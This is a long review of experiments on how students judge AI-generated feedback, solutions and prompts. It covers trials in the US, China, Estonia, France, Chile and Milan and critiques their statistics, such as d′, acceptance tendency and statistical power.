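In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) mixed flawed comments with sound ones to test directly how well students filter feedback. Students in a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then made eight suggestions for each draft, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed suggestions were an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a misinterpretation of possible results, and a structure that does not suit a proposal.

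The main comparison randomly assigned 129 students to two groups. Both groups accepted or rejected suggestions one at a time, and one group also had to write a brief reason for each decision. All students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. The d′ and acceptance tendency below come from applying the usual formulas to the groups' average percentages.

| Group | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance tendency |
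|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Decision and written reason | 86% | 41% | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Writing reasons improved students' judgement rather than just making them suspicious. They accepted far fewer flawed suggestions, with a significant drop for each of the four kinds. They also accepted slightly more sound suggestions, though that rise could be chance. If only one suggestion in ten were flawed, the 24-percentage-point drop in accepting flawed ones would prevent two or three bad decisions per hundred suggestions.

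Deciding on each suggestion separately did not seem to help. In the decision-only group, 31% of students accepted all eight suggestions, about the same as the 32% in a third group that could accept everything with one choice. Among students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted all eight, often giving very short or repeated reasons.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of spending more time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, those who wrote reasons spent a median of about five minutes on their decisions, compared with two minutes for the others. Being asked for reasons may also have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad, although that suspicion alone would probably have lowered acceptance of the sound ones too.

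Some students made the right decision for a poor reason. Among those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it was or might be false. Another 18 objected only that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it. One asked why a writer would propose evidence against their own side, but that reasoning would also lead students to reject good counterarguments. Those who realized the theory might be invented looked for the source, knew enough about theories of learning to doubt it, or held off until they could check it. Tao and colleagues suspect that written reasons mostly help students who already know the subject, but the activity was anonymous and they had not measured prior knowledge.

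The requirement to write reasons is a prompt during the task rather than training. Tao and colleagues did not test whether students kept judging comments more carefully when they no longer had to write reasons, or whether their revised proposals were better.

Dai (2026), in *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction*, randomly assigned 120 undergraduate English majors in China to four groups of 30 and trained three of the groups before they revised their essays. One group spent 15 to 25 minutes learning a four-step script: identify the type of problem a comment addresses, judge whether the comment is valid and relevant, turn it into a specific revision, and check the result. A second group practised predicting their own essay scores and comparing the predictions with teachers' marks. A third did both, and the control group received AI comments without training.

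Over three essays, the control group's revisions raised their marks by an average of 3.1 points out of 100, compared with 6.1 for the script group, 4.6 for the prediction group and 7.9 for the combined group. The script's three-point advantage is about 0.4 standard deviations of students' initial scores. The students who learned the script kept an advantage on the last essay, which everyone revised without AI, so they may have learned something about revising in general.

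Dai's figures on how students used the comments are less dependable. The script group's effective adoption rate (the share of comments that students adopted and that improved the text) is 68% in the table but 62% in the text. The text also reports rates for the control and prediction groups, although Dai says that only the groups using the script had this measured directly. The script groups also filled in a sheet explaining their decision on each comment, so their training was combined with a requirement much like the one Tao and colleagues tested.

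The research team checked the AI comments for accuracy before students saw them, so it is unclear whether the script would help students reject bad ones. The script did not make students better judges of their own essays. Those who used it predicted marks that were off by an average of 4.4 points, against 4.2 in the control group. The prediction group was off by 2.3 points. That group had started out more accurate, but it was still more accurate after Dai adjusted for this.

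## A short text about ChatGPT's limits: the Estonian experiment

Dai's writing students spent at least 15 minutes learning how to handle AI comments. A simpler option is to give students a page or two to read about what chatbots get wrong. Puppart and Aru tested this in October 2024 with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Students who read the text accepted slightly fewer wrong solutions than the control group, but that difference could easily be chance. They also rejected almost twice as many correct solutions.

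### What the students read

All the students first read a general introduction that presented ChatGPT as a useful tool for tasks such as translating, summarising and writing code. The 17 students in the control group read nothing else. The other 19 also read a longer text about how ChatGPT works, how to write prompts, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely. They spent 4.3 minutes reading on average, compared with 0.9 minutes in the control group, so the longer text took 3.4 minutes.

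According to the longer text, ChatGPT builds an answer by predicting the next word, much as a person would be more likely to complete "The dog is" with "furry" than with "bottle". Screenshots showed its typical mistakes, such as describing the Estonian statesman Jaan Tõnisson as a wrestler. Students also read that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong, and that it can explain quantum physics correctly and then fail at a simple logic problem. The text ended by advising students to ask the same question several times in different words, ask for step-by-step reasoning, and check facts in other sources.

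Little of this advice could help in the test that followed. Students judged a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution to each puzzle, so they could not ask again unless they opened ChatGPT themselves, and looking up facts does not settle a logic puzzle. The warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes in mathematics and logic applied to all eight puzzles, so it gave students as much reason to doubt the four right solutions as the four wrong ones.

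### How they judged the solutions

The students believed they were taking part in a study of motivation. They saw the puzzles in random order, had no time limit, and were instructed to answer as many correctly as possible. For each puzzle, they either accepted ChatGPT's solution or rejected it and chose an answer themselves.

In one of the puzzles, Tiit believes his clock is 5 minutes fast, but it is really 10 minutes slow. Leo believes his clock is 10 minutes slow, but it is really 5 minutes fast. When Tiit thinks it is 12:00, what time does Leo think it is? Tiit's clock must show 12:05, so the true time is 12:15. Leo's clock then shows 12:20, and Leo thinks it is 12:30. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, went wrong at the first step by taking Tiit's clock to show 11:55.

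Half of the 36 students accepted this solution. Of the 18 who rejected it, 17 then chose a wrong answer. Across the four puzzles with wrong solutions, students rejected ChatGPT's solution 69 times and then found the right answer 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Some students may have seen that a solution was wrong without being able to solve the puzzle. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, for instance, ChatGPT gave one object a weight of −200 grams, though 19 students still accepted that solution.

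The accept-or-solve procedure also makes under-reliance hard to interpret. Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the options so that students would not reject every solution to do the puzzles themselves. When ChatGPT was right, this left only wrong options. One puzzle asks in how many ways someone can pick two training days a week that are not consecutive. The correct answer is 14, which ChatGPT gave, so the options were 16, 12, 10 and 8. A student who preferred to work it out alone and got 14 had no way to enter it, and the researchers counted the rejection as under-reliance. The longer text ended with a reminder that ChatGPT does not replace thinking, which may have encouraged students to work the puzzles out alone.

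### What the text changed

Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the control group. They rejected 36.8% of the right ones, compared with 19.1%. Only the second difference was statistically significant (d = 0.78, p = 0.025).

The measure d′, calculated here from group averages, shows how well students told right solutions from wrong ones. Students who read the longer text accepted 63.2% of the right solutions (z = 0.34) and 48.7% of the wrong ones (z = −0.03), so their d′ is 0.37. The control group's d′ is 0.73. The last two columns of the table give the share of sound decisions (accepting a right solution or rejecting a wrong one) if ChatGPT were right half the time, as in the experiment, or nine times in ten.

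| Group | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | d′ | Acceptance tendency | Sound decisions, ChatGPT right 50% of the time | Sound decisions, ChatGPT right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 63% | 77% |
| Longer text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | 0.15 | 57% | 62% |

The gap between the groups grows from 5 percentage points to 15 as ChatGPT becomes more accurate. At these rates, students who had read the longer text would make sound decisions more often than the control group only if ChatGPT were wrong more than 71% of the time. These figures are illustrations based on group averages, and they assume that the rate at which students accept right solutions and the rate at which they accept wrong ones would each stay the same however often ChatGPT was right.

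The table gives better evidence that the text made students more suspicious than that it made them worse at judging solutions. The fall in acceptance tendency is about twice its standard error. The difference in d′ (0.36) is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 0.34 if the four averages are treated as independent, so the table does not establish that students' judgment got worse.

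The students who read the longer text believed they had learned from it. On a four-point scale, they agreed more strongly than the control group that they were better informed about how ChatGPT works (3.37 against 2.77) and how to use it wisely (3.42 against 2.77). The difference was small and not significant for its limitations (2.95 against 2.77), although these took up much of the text. The control group's score for limitations is odd, since those students had read about ChatGPT's strengths and nothing about its limitations. Students may have agreed out of politeness.

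Students who read the longer text did not take longer to decide, averaging 1.56 minutes per puzzle compared with 1.64 in the control group. Across both groups, students who spent longer on the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (rank correlation −0.41), which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that quick thinking leads to over-reliance. But students who spent longer on the right solutions also rejected more of those (0.35). The researchers had expected slower students to make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Slower students instead tended to reject more solutions, right or wrong, perhaps because students who doubted a solution took longer over it.

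### How much 36 students can show

Puppart and Aru conclude that the text did not reduce over-reliance, and they suspect that a larger study would not find a large effect either. Their study was too small to support this. With groups of 19 and 17 students, the usual test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.96 standard deviations. For over-reliance, that is about 28 percentage points, so the text would have had to halve the number of wrong solutions students accepted.

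The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 27-point fall in accepted wrong solutions to a 13-point rise. The experiment could easily have missed a 10-point fall in over-reliance, and even a fall of that size would make a three- or four-minute text well worth using if it did no harm elsewhere. The size of the harm the experiment did find is also uncertain, with an interval of 2 to 33 points for the increase in right solutions rejected.

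The reported p-value for over-reliance, 0.236, matches a one-sided test, which checks only for a reduction. A two-sided test, the usual choice and the one used for under-reliance, gives about 0.47. The fall in over-reliance is not significant on either test, but 0.236 makes the evidence for a benefit look somewhat stronger than it is.

The sample was also self-selected. Puppart and Aru invited 72 schools, of which 10 took part and forwarded the invitation to their students. The 42 students who finished could win one of five €20 bookshop vouchers. Volunteers may care more about mathematics or AI than their classmates do, and they may try less hard than they would for a mark. The overall rate of 52% for accepting wrong solutions may therefore be too low or too high for Estonian students in general.

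Random assignment should make the two groups comparable even if the volunteers are unusual, but the researchers then excluded five students for reading the longer text in under 30 seconds. They excluded a sixth student for rushing through the whole questionnaire. Only the group with the longer text could lose students for skimming it, and it lost about one in five that way. The remaining students were probably more careful than the control group, and careful students may like to solve puzzles themselves. Some of the extra rejections may therefore come from this difference between the groups rather than from the text itself. A school that hands out such a text will also have students who skim it, and the results do not cover them.

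### Why suspicion may be the simplest explanation

Puppart and Aru offer two explanations for why over-reliance did not clearly fall. The text may have failed to raise AI literacy, perhaps because students already knew about ChatGPT's limitations. Or AI literacy may not affect over-reliance directly, since people prefer to avoid mental effort and knowing more about chatbots does not change that preference. The similar decision times are consistent with students' habits staying the same.

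Puppart and Aru find the rise in under-reliance harder to explain. Earlier research has shown that people who see an algorithm make mistakes may turn against it even when it is right. Puppart and Aru doubt that this happened here, because a general aversion should have made students reject more wrong solutions too. But the students did reject more of them, by 7 points. If the text had only made students more suspicious, leaving their d′ at the control group's 0.73, the fall in right solutions accepted from 81% to 63% would imply a fall in wrong solutions accepted from 56% to about 35%. That 21-point drop lies inside the confidence interval for the observed change, so the results are compatible with general suspicion, which a warning that applied equally to every puzzle could easily produce.

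The text may even have encouraged it, because students read that ChatGPT's errors appear unpredictably. This is often true, but a student who believes it has no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Puppart and Aru suggest that future lessons should also describe the kinds of task on which ChatGPT is reliable. Students could then adjust their trust to the task.

### Earlier texts and one-line disclaimers

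Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did help. In Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), participants who read a brief caution that a machine-learning model performs worse on data unlike its training data relied on the model less when it was wrong. Morrill and Noetel reported in 2023 that a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Both experiments came before schools had much experience with chatbots, and Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated AI systems in such studies differently from ChatGPT. Unlike the Estonian text, Chiang and Yin's caution also told people when to be careful.

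They also overstate the results of a test of disclaimers, the one-line reminders that many chatbots display, when they cite it as evidence that such reminders reduce both kinds of mistake. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 American adults two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the law school entrance test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

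On the logic questions, participants who saw the reminder switched to the right advice 71% of the time, compared with 66% in the control group, and to the wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 56%. By the usual formula, d′, which measures how well participants told right advice from wrong, rises from about 0.3 to 0.7. That would be a real improvement in judgement. On the jars, if participants who moved more than halfway towards the advice count as having switched, d′ is about 0.6 with or without the reminder.

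Bo and colleagues also tested two other interventions and measured success on the jars in three ways. That makes 12 comparisons of how much more often people followed good advice than bad. Only the reminder's effect on the logic questions was significant (p = 0.04), and 12 tests will often produce one such result by chance. All participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with, whereas the Estonian students saw the puzzle and ChatGPT's solution together.

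A test in a real course had a similar result but a weaker design. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 199 computer science students in Canada a GPT-4 tutor for a database assignment. The tutor happened to handle the first question badly, and students who revised their answers with its help lost marks on average. Those whose tutor ended each reply with a disclaimer lost 0.05 of a mark, and the others lost 0.14 (p = 0.06). Because the tutor's help on this question was mostly poor, general suspicion would have protected students as well as good judgement.

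A warning had almost no effect on whether medical students followed advice attributed to ChatGPT. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 students to diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them advice in favour of the diagnosis they had not chosen. Half also saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." These students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who saw no warning. Students followed the advice so rarely that a warning could hardly have reduced how often they did so. Each case also fitted both diagnoses, so the trial does not test whether students can tell good advice from bad.

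Warnings sometimes work better in simpler tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from a biased AI system. Telling them its error rate reduced their mistakes in one experiment, and a general warning did the same in another. In the third, people who received a general warning still followed the AI's wrong suggestions, but they copied its bias less when they later worked alone.

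Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this kind of research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look more promising. In one study they cite, such descriptions helped people verify errors and rely on AI appropriately in three kinds of task, but there are few studies like it. The timing of the help may matter too. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026), students who had to reflect during the task accepted 39.7% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% without reflection. They still usually followed its correct recommendations.

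Nobody seems to have repeated the Estonian experiment with a larger sample. The nearest successor, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), tests AI literacy teaching using a science task instead of maths puzzles.

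## A two-hour workshop for French middle-school students

The Estonian students spent about four minutes reading about ChatGPT before judging its solutions. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave French students aged 13 to 15 two hours of practice in questioning a chatbot, and two days later recorded how they used one. The trained students handled vague questions and vague answers better than students who had not attended. The researchers did not test whether the students could spot a confident but false answer.

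### What the workshop taught

The facilitators explained how a language model generates text, why its answers can be incomplete or wrong, and why a fluent answer still needs checking. The class discussed common problems in chatbot answers, and students worked in small groups on prompts (the text a user types into a chatbot). Each group received a goal and a first prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer. They tried it, judged the answer, and then revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

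The prediction step gave students feedback on their judgement. A student who expects a prompt to work and then reads a useless answer learns that this kind of prompt can fail. The Estonian students read that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but the text gave them no practice in working out when.

The test used the science problems from Abdelghani's earlier study of untrained students, and the workshop avoided those problems and their subject. Each student had 90 minutes for six problems and followed the same steps as in that study, from using or replacing a suggested prompt to explaining the solution. Three of the suggested prompts were precise, and the other three left out something the chatbot needed, so it would tend to answer in generalities. (In an invented example, the problem asks why a particular pond freezes from the top down, but the vague prompt asks only how water freezes.) Students did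 not know that some of the prompts were vague.

### Choosing prompts

The final sample had 76 trained students and 40 in a control group that took the same test without a workshop. In the table, d′ measures how well students told precise prompts from vague ones, not right answers from wrong ones. The d′ and acceptance tendency values come from applying the usual formulas to each group's percentages.

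| Group | Precise prompts accepted | Vague prompts accepted | d′ for prompts | Acceptance tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Trained students accepted significantly fewer vague prompts (p = 0.022). They also accepted slightly fewer precise ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues report that trained students were less likely to accept prompts overall, with the same odds ratio (0.47) as for vague prompts alone. That ratio is almost certainly for vague prompts, because overall acceptance fell by only about 10 percentage points.

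If the workshop had changed only students' readiness to say no, the small fall for precise prompts implies that the figure for vague ones would have fallen to about 61%. It fell to 51.5%. This suggests some gain in judgement, but the evidence is weak. The mean of students' individual d′ scores was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.150). Clerc and colleagues also did not find a significantly larger effect on vague prompts than on precise ones (p = 0.228).

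They also found no difference in response bias (p = 0.746), but this doesn't rule out general wariness. Their measure of bias, β, is the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at the student's cut-off. When the curves nearly coincide, as they do here, that ratio stays close to 1 wherever the cut-off lies. The percentages in the table give a β of about 0.8 for both groups, although acceptance tendency fell by almost half. The fall in acceptance tendency is better established than the rise in d′. If every decision counts as independent, the fall is about 2.6 times its standard error, against 1.1 for the rise in d′.

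A student who rejects a prompt can still get help from the chatbot by writing a better one. General wariness is therefore less harmful in this workshop than in Estonia, where students who rejected ChatGPT's solution had to solve the puzzle alone.

### Judging answers and asking again

Students who accepted a vague prompt usually got a vague answer, and it made sense to ask a follow-up question. Trained students did so in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 27.9% in the control group (d = 0.80, p < 0.001). This was the largest behavioral difference between the groups. The students who were best at noticing vague prompts had probably already rejected them, which would make the gap harder to detect in the remaining cases.

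The comparison covers only vague prompts, so trained students may also have asked more follow-up questions after good answers. Asking again out of habit would still be useful, since an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds, while accepting a useless answer can leave the student with the whole problem wrong.

Students' ratings of the answers give better evidence of judgement. In the control group, the odds of calling an answer correct were about twice as high after a precise prompt as after a vague one (odds ratio 2.06). The workshop multiplied this ratio by 2.52 (p = 0.012), which would make it about 5 among trained students. If the workshop had only made students more suspicious of all answers, the odds would have fallen after both kinds of prompt and the ratio would have stayed about the same. Clerc and colleagues sometimes call this outcome accuracy, but their conclusion follows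 only if the outcome is the probability of calling an answer correct.

The study's weakness is that the researchers judged the quality of each answer by the quality of the prompt. To protect students' privacy, they did not collect the conversations, so they never saw the answers that students rated. They did check that vague prompts generally produced poor answers. But in the earlier study, almost a third of vague prompts got a good answer, and a student who rated such an answer highly would count as a poor judge. Trained students had also just spent two hours learning that vague prompts lead to poor answers, so some may have marked an answer down because of its prompt, without reading the answer more carefully.

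### What rejecting a good prompt cost

Students in the control group scored 4.29 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a precise prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Trained students scored 1.61 points higher when they replaced one. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.009). Abdelghani and colleagues had already found that untrained students often write worse prompts than the ones they reject, and the workshop gave students practice in revising prompts. Wariness therefore seems to do less harm when students also know what to do after rejecting a prompt.

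This comparison includes few students because it counts only those who rejected at least one precise prompt and accepted at least one, and the control group rejected only about 25 in total. Students also chose which prompts to reject, and may have done so on problems they already found difficult, so the figures do not isolate the effect of rejecting a prompt.

Across all six problems, trained students averaged 11.4 out of 20 and the control group averaged 10.3. A random trained student would outscore a random control student about 62% of the time. The difference was just significant in the rank-based test that Clerc and colleagues used (p = 0.040), but an ordinary comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.10. GPT-4o marked the explanations, and on a sample of about a tenth of them, it agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with one another.

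Neither group did especially well, even though students could use a chatbot throughout the test. The activity was not graded, which may have reduced their effort. One student scored 18.3, so the problems were manageable in the time. Because students had the chatbot's help, the scores do not show whether anyone learned more science.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The school's timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, which makes this a quasi-experiment. The groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but nobody tested their knowledge of science. The 40 control students came from two year groups, probably from only two or three classes, so one good science teacher could account for part of the difference in scores. Clerc and colleagues accounted for each student making several decisions but not for classmates sharing teachers and lessons, so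 their p-values are probably too small. This matters little for the follow-up questions, where the gap between the groups is large, but a great deal for the final scores, where it is barely significant.

Absences may also have biased the comparison. Of the 162 students who began, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, which Clerc and colleagues attribute to end-of-year scheduling. Another 19 did not finish all six problems. Trained students had to attend two sessions to be included, while control students had to attend only one. If a school trip removed a whole class, the loss probably didn't affect the comparison, but if the missing students were less keen on school, the trained group ended up with more motivated students than the control group.

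The control group also had no substitute lesson. Two hours on another topic with the same facilitators would have separated the effect of the content from the effect of the attention. The trained students may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In the workshop they had judged a prompt, tried it, evaluated the answer and decided whether to continue, and the test followed almost the same steps with a new subject. The results therefore show transfer to another subject, but they are much weaker evidence of transfer to homework, where nobody gives students a suggested prompt to judge.

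Most students used GPT-4o mini, but some used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-nano or GPT-3.5-turbo when that service failed. This is a minor problem, because Clerc and colleagues checked that the vague prompts produced poor answers from these models too. The lack of a delayed test is more serious, because two days is a short time and students may have dropped their new habits by the start of the next school year.

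Clerc and colleagues chose not to measure whether students check facts against outside sources, notice when a chatbot flatters them, or decide when to leave AI alone. A student who followed every lesson of the workshop could write a precise prompt, get a complete and fluent answer with one false claim in it, and have no reason to ask again. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (2026), a trial in Chongqing, did plant factual errors in the advice that students judged.

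### Why questionnaires missed the effect

All the French students rated their attitudes to AI and their habits of monitoring their own thinking. Neither set of ratings predicted how they behaved with the chatbot or how well they did. The correlations with final scores were 0.01 for attitudes to AI and 0.04 for monitoring habits. In the earlier study of 63 students, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling precise prompts from vague ones, but there was no reliable link of that kind among these 116.

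Trained students' answers to the AI questionnaire barely changed after the workshop. Their attitude to AI became slightly more positive, if it changed at all (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple comparisons), which is some evidence that two hours on a chatbot's failings did not make them suspicious of AI in general. If Clerc and colleagues had relied on the questionnaire, they would have concluded that the workshop did almost nothing.

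Questionnaires can also make students look more capable than they are. In *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (2026), Das, Thompson and Bego surveyed 212 new engineering students at the University of Louisville. Students' ratings of their own AI literacy had almost no relation to their scores on an 11-question test (r = 0.07). Heavier users of AI rated themselves higher but answered fewer questions correctly (55% against 60%). The test was not very consistent, which would weaken any correlation, but correcting for this raises it only to about 0.11.

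Schools often evaluate AI literacy lessons only with student ratings. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) describes one-off workshops in three government schools, with surveys of 205 students before and 163 after. The surveys asked about knowledge and confidence, so they did not measure whether students used chatbots differently. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) comes closer to measuring behaviour, because an AI system graded the prompts that students wrote in secondary classrooms in East Asia. The prompts improved with practice, but the study had no untrained comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the lesson caused the improvement.

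### Lessons on checking, recognising and trusting AI

A lesson in the United States taught students to check a model's answers against other sources, which the French workshop left out. *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response* describes the 2.5-hour lesson on hallucinations, which Li, Liu and colleagues taught during a summer course for high-school students in June 2025. Nineteen of the 30 students took part in the research. The lesson covered three limits of a model: it has little information about events after its training data ends, it can invent plausible citations, and it tends to agree with the user. Students also learned to use tools that search the web.

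Before and after the lesson, the researchers logged students' work on two tasks that a chatbot was likely to get wrong. One was answering questions about recent events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour. The other was finding ten links to support one side of a debate. After the lesson, students took far more precautions on the questions about recent events, but their behaviour on the link task hardly changed.

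All 19 had said before the lesson that they knew chatbots could be wrong, and how much they knew about hallucinations was not related to how carefully they worked. Differences in effort may explain the uneven result. A student can check a recent event with one search, or avoid the problem by choosing a chatbot that searches the web, but ten links need ten checks. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from doing the same kind of task a second time.

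Teaching students to recognise AI-made content differs from teaching them to judge whether it is true. *Fostering Critical Thinking Toward AI-Generated Content in Middle School Students* (Ignat, 2026) tested five 50-minute sessions in Arad, Romania. Trained students' accuracy at sorting ten texts and images into AI-made and human-made rose from 51.25% to 68.5%, while a control group did not improve significantly. Half the items came from each source, so a student who called everything AI-made would score only 50%, and the gain could not have come from simply labelling more items AI-made.

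The reported student numbers are inconsistent, however. Ignat reports 275 students in two parallel classes, or nearly 140 in each, but the gender counts and statistical tests fit groups of 40. Even if the gain is real, recognizing that a chatbot wrote a text does not help a student who typed the question and already knows where the answer came from.

In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, a semester-long study, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates on a visual analytics course to think first and then consult the AI, to use the AI and then evaluate its output, or to use it freely. The AI was a small model that ran on students' own laptops and made frequent mistakes, which the researchers wanted students to notice. Among the 42 students who completed all three surveys, those who had to think first trusted the AI least at the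 end (5.65, against 6.60 with free use, adjusted for initial trust). Those who had to evaluate the output scored 6.22, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

Lower trust is appropriate for a weak model, but the survey cannot show whether students became better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. One student who had seen the small model hallucinate wrote, "I can't imagine how much bigger models hallucinate". Bigger models generally hallucinate less, so this student seems to have applied a sound lesson about the small model to models that deserve more trust.

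In *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026), Gallegos measured learning with a real exam. All students on an econometrics course in Chile could use a chatbot built from the course materials. Before the midterm, Gallegos emailed a random third of them to encourage them to try it. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, but grades did not improve. Before the final exam, Gallegos sent a new random half three emails on how to use it, advising them to work through problems step by step, generate practice questions and verify answers. Among the 289 students analysed, those assigned to receive these emails scored 0.21 standard deviations higher and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. They gained on open-response questions but not on multiple-choice ones.

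Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the French comparison, although three emails are a much smaller intervention than a workshop. Students who got the advice also reported using the chatbot more like a tutor. Gallegos did not measure whether they verified its answers, so the gain may come more from practice questions and step-by-step work than from catching mistakes.

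## Training in reasoning, with and without AI access: trials in Milan and Chongqing

Gallegos's emails and the French workshop taught students how to use a chatbot. Schools can also teach general reasoning skills, such as asking why a plan should work and what would make it fail, and hope that students apply them to a chatbot's answers. But a student who can get a finished answer in seconds has less need to reason about it. To find out whether students keep using these skills, researchers have to vary both the training and the access to AI. Two recent trials, in Milan and Chongqing, China, did this.

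### Crossing training with AI access

In a two-by-two design, researchers randomly assign training and, separately, access to AI, which makes four groups. Suppose the students then write an argument and a marker scores the reasoning out of ten, with these invented averages.

| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No training** | 4 | 5 |
| **Training** | 6 | 7 |

In the table, training adds two points with or without AI, so students who have a chatbot still use what they learned. If the group with both had scored only 5, training would have added nothing for students with a chatbot. If it had scored 9, training would have helped students with a chatbot more than those without one. The interaction is the training effect with AI minus the training effect without it. It is 0 in the table, but would be −2 if the group with both had scored 5 and +2 if it had scored 9.

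In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam without a language model, with optional access to one, or with optional access and about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%, and trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with access. No group had the training without the model, so the trial cannot show whether the lesson would have helped by itself or measure the interaction between training and access. That missing group matters more when testing a lesson in reasoning, which might well help students who have no AI.

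Interactions are also hard to detect, because they combine the chance variation of all four groups. With equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average training effect, so detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes four times as many students as detecting the effect itself. In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) found that 19 of 27 factorial experiments in leading economics journals used an analysis that ignored interactions. In an earlier version of the paper, they warned that most experiments are too small to detect interactions, and that estimates of interactions that reach significance are probably too large.

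### The game and the business case

In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) report a two-by-two trial with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. The students were in 13 classes of the same introductory management course, and everyone in a class got the same treatment.

| Group | Classes | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 249 |
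| Training only | 3 | 256 |
| ChatGPT only | 3 | 197 |
| Both | 4 | 351 |

The training was a short game with 12 two-choice questions about policies in an imaginary city. It covered causal thinking, coherent logic (a clear chain from cause to effect), falsifiability (stating what would show a claim to be wrong) and mechanisms (explaining why a cause has its effect). Each part began with worked examples, and after every question students saw an explanation of the correct answer. The content was presented to students as critical thinking skills and was unrelated to AI.

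The other students played a placebo game, with the same city and questions but no lessons, examples or feedback. This is a better comparison than in the French workshop, where the control group did nothing extra. Trained students scored higher in the game and finished it almost three minutes sooner, although they had more to read.

All students then advised the university shop on how to get more of Bocconi's 144,000 alumni to notice and buy its merchandise. They wrote about 180 words, using information on products, prices and sales. Students in the ChatGPT groups could use GPT-4o in a separate browser tab, and 90.5% of them reported complying, which presumably means they used it. Students had 45 minutes for the case according to the main text, but they probably had less, because the whole session, including the surveys and the game, took about 45 minutes according to the appendix.

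Twenty master's students marked the answers without knowing which group had written them, after three hours of training and with a detailed rubric. Three of them marked each answer from 1 to 5 on awareness (whether alumni would notice the merchandise) and usage (whether they would buy it), and the average of these marks is the main score. OpenAI's GPT-5 also rated each answer 30 times, from 1 to 5, for coherent logic, falsifiability and mechanisms. Other software counted the ideas and measured how much they differed in meaning, both within an answer and between students.

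### Students still used the training when they had ChatGPT

The table gives the effect of training, in standard deviations, on students without ChatGPT and on students with it. The second column is the first plus the interaction between training and ChatGPT access. The values are calculated from the coefficients that Asirvatham and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Training effect without ChatGPT | Training effect with ChatGPT |
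|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Falsifiability | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Coherent logic | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Number of ideas | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Variety of ideas within an answer | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Distance from other students' ideas | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Raters' score | −0.13 | −0.03 |

Trained students who had ChatGPT used the reasoning they had been taught at least as much as trained students who did not. Students who had ChatGPT but no training scored about the same as the control group on mechanisms and falsifiability, so ChatGPT did not produce this reasoning unprompted. Some trained students may have asked ChatGPT to add the conditions under which their plan would fail, but they still had to know that such conditions were worth asking for. Training also widened the range of ideas by about the same amount with or without ChatGPT. ChatGPT by itself added about two ideas per answer but had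 little effect on their variety.

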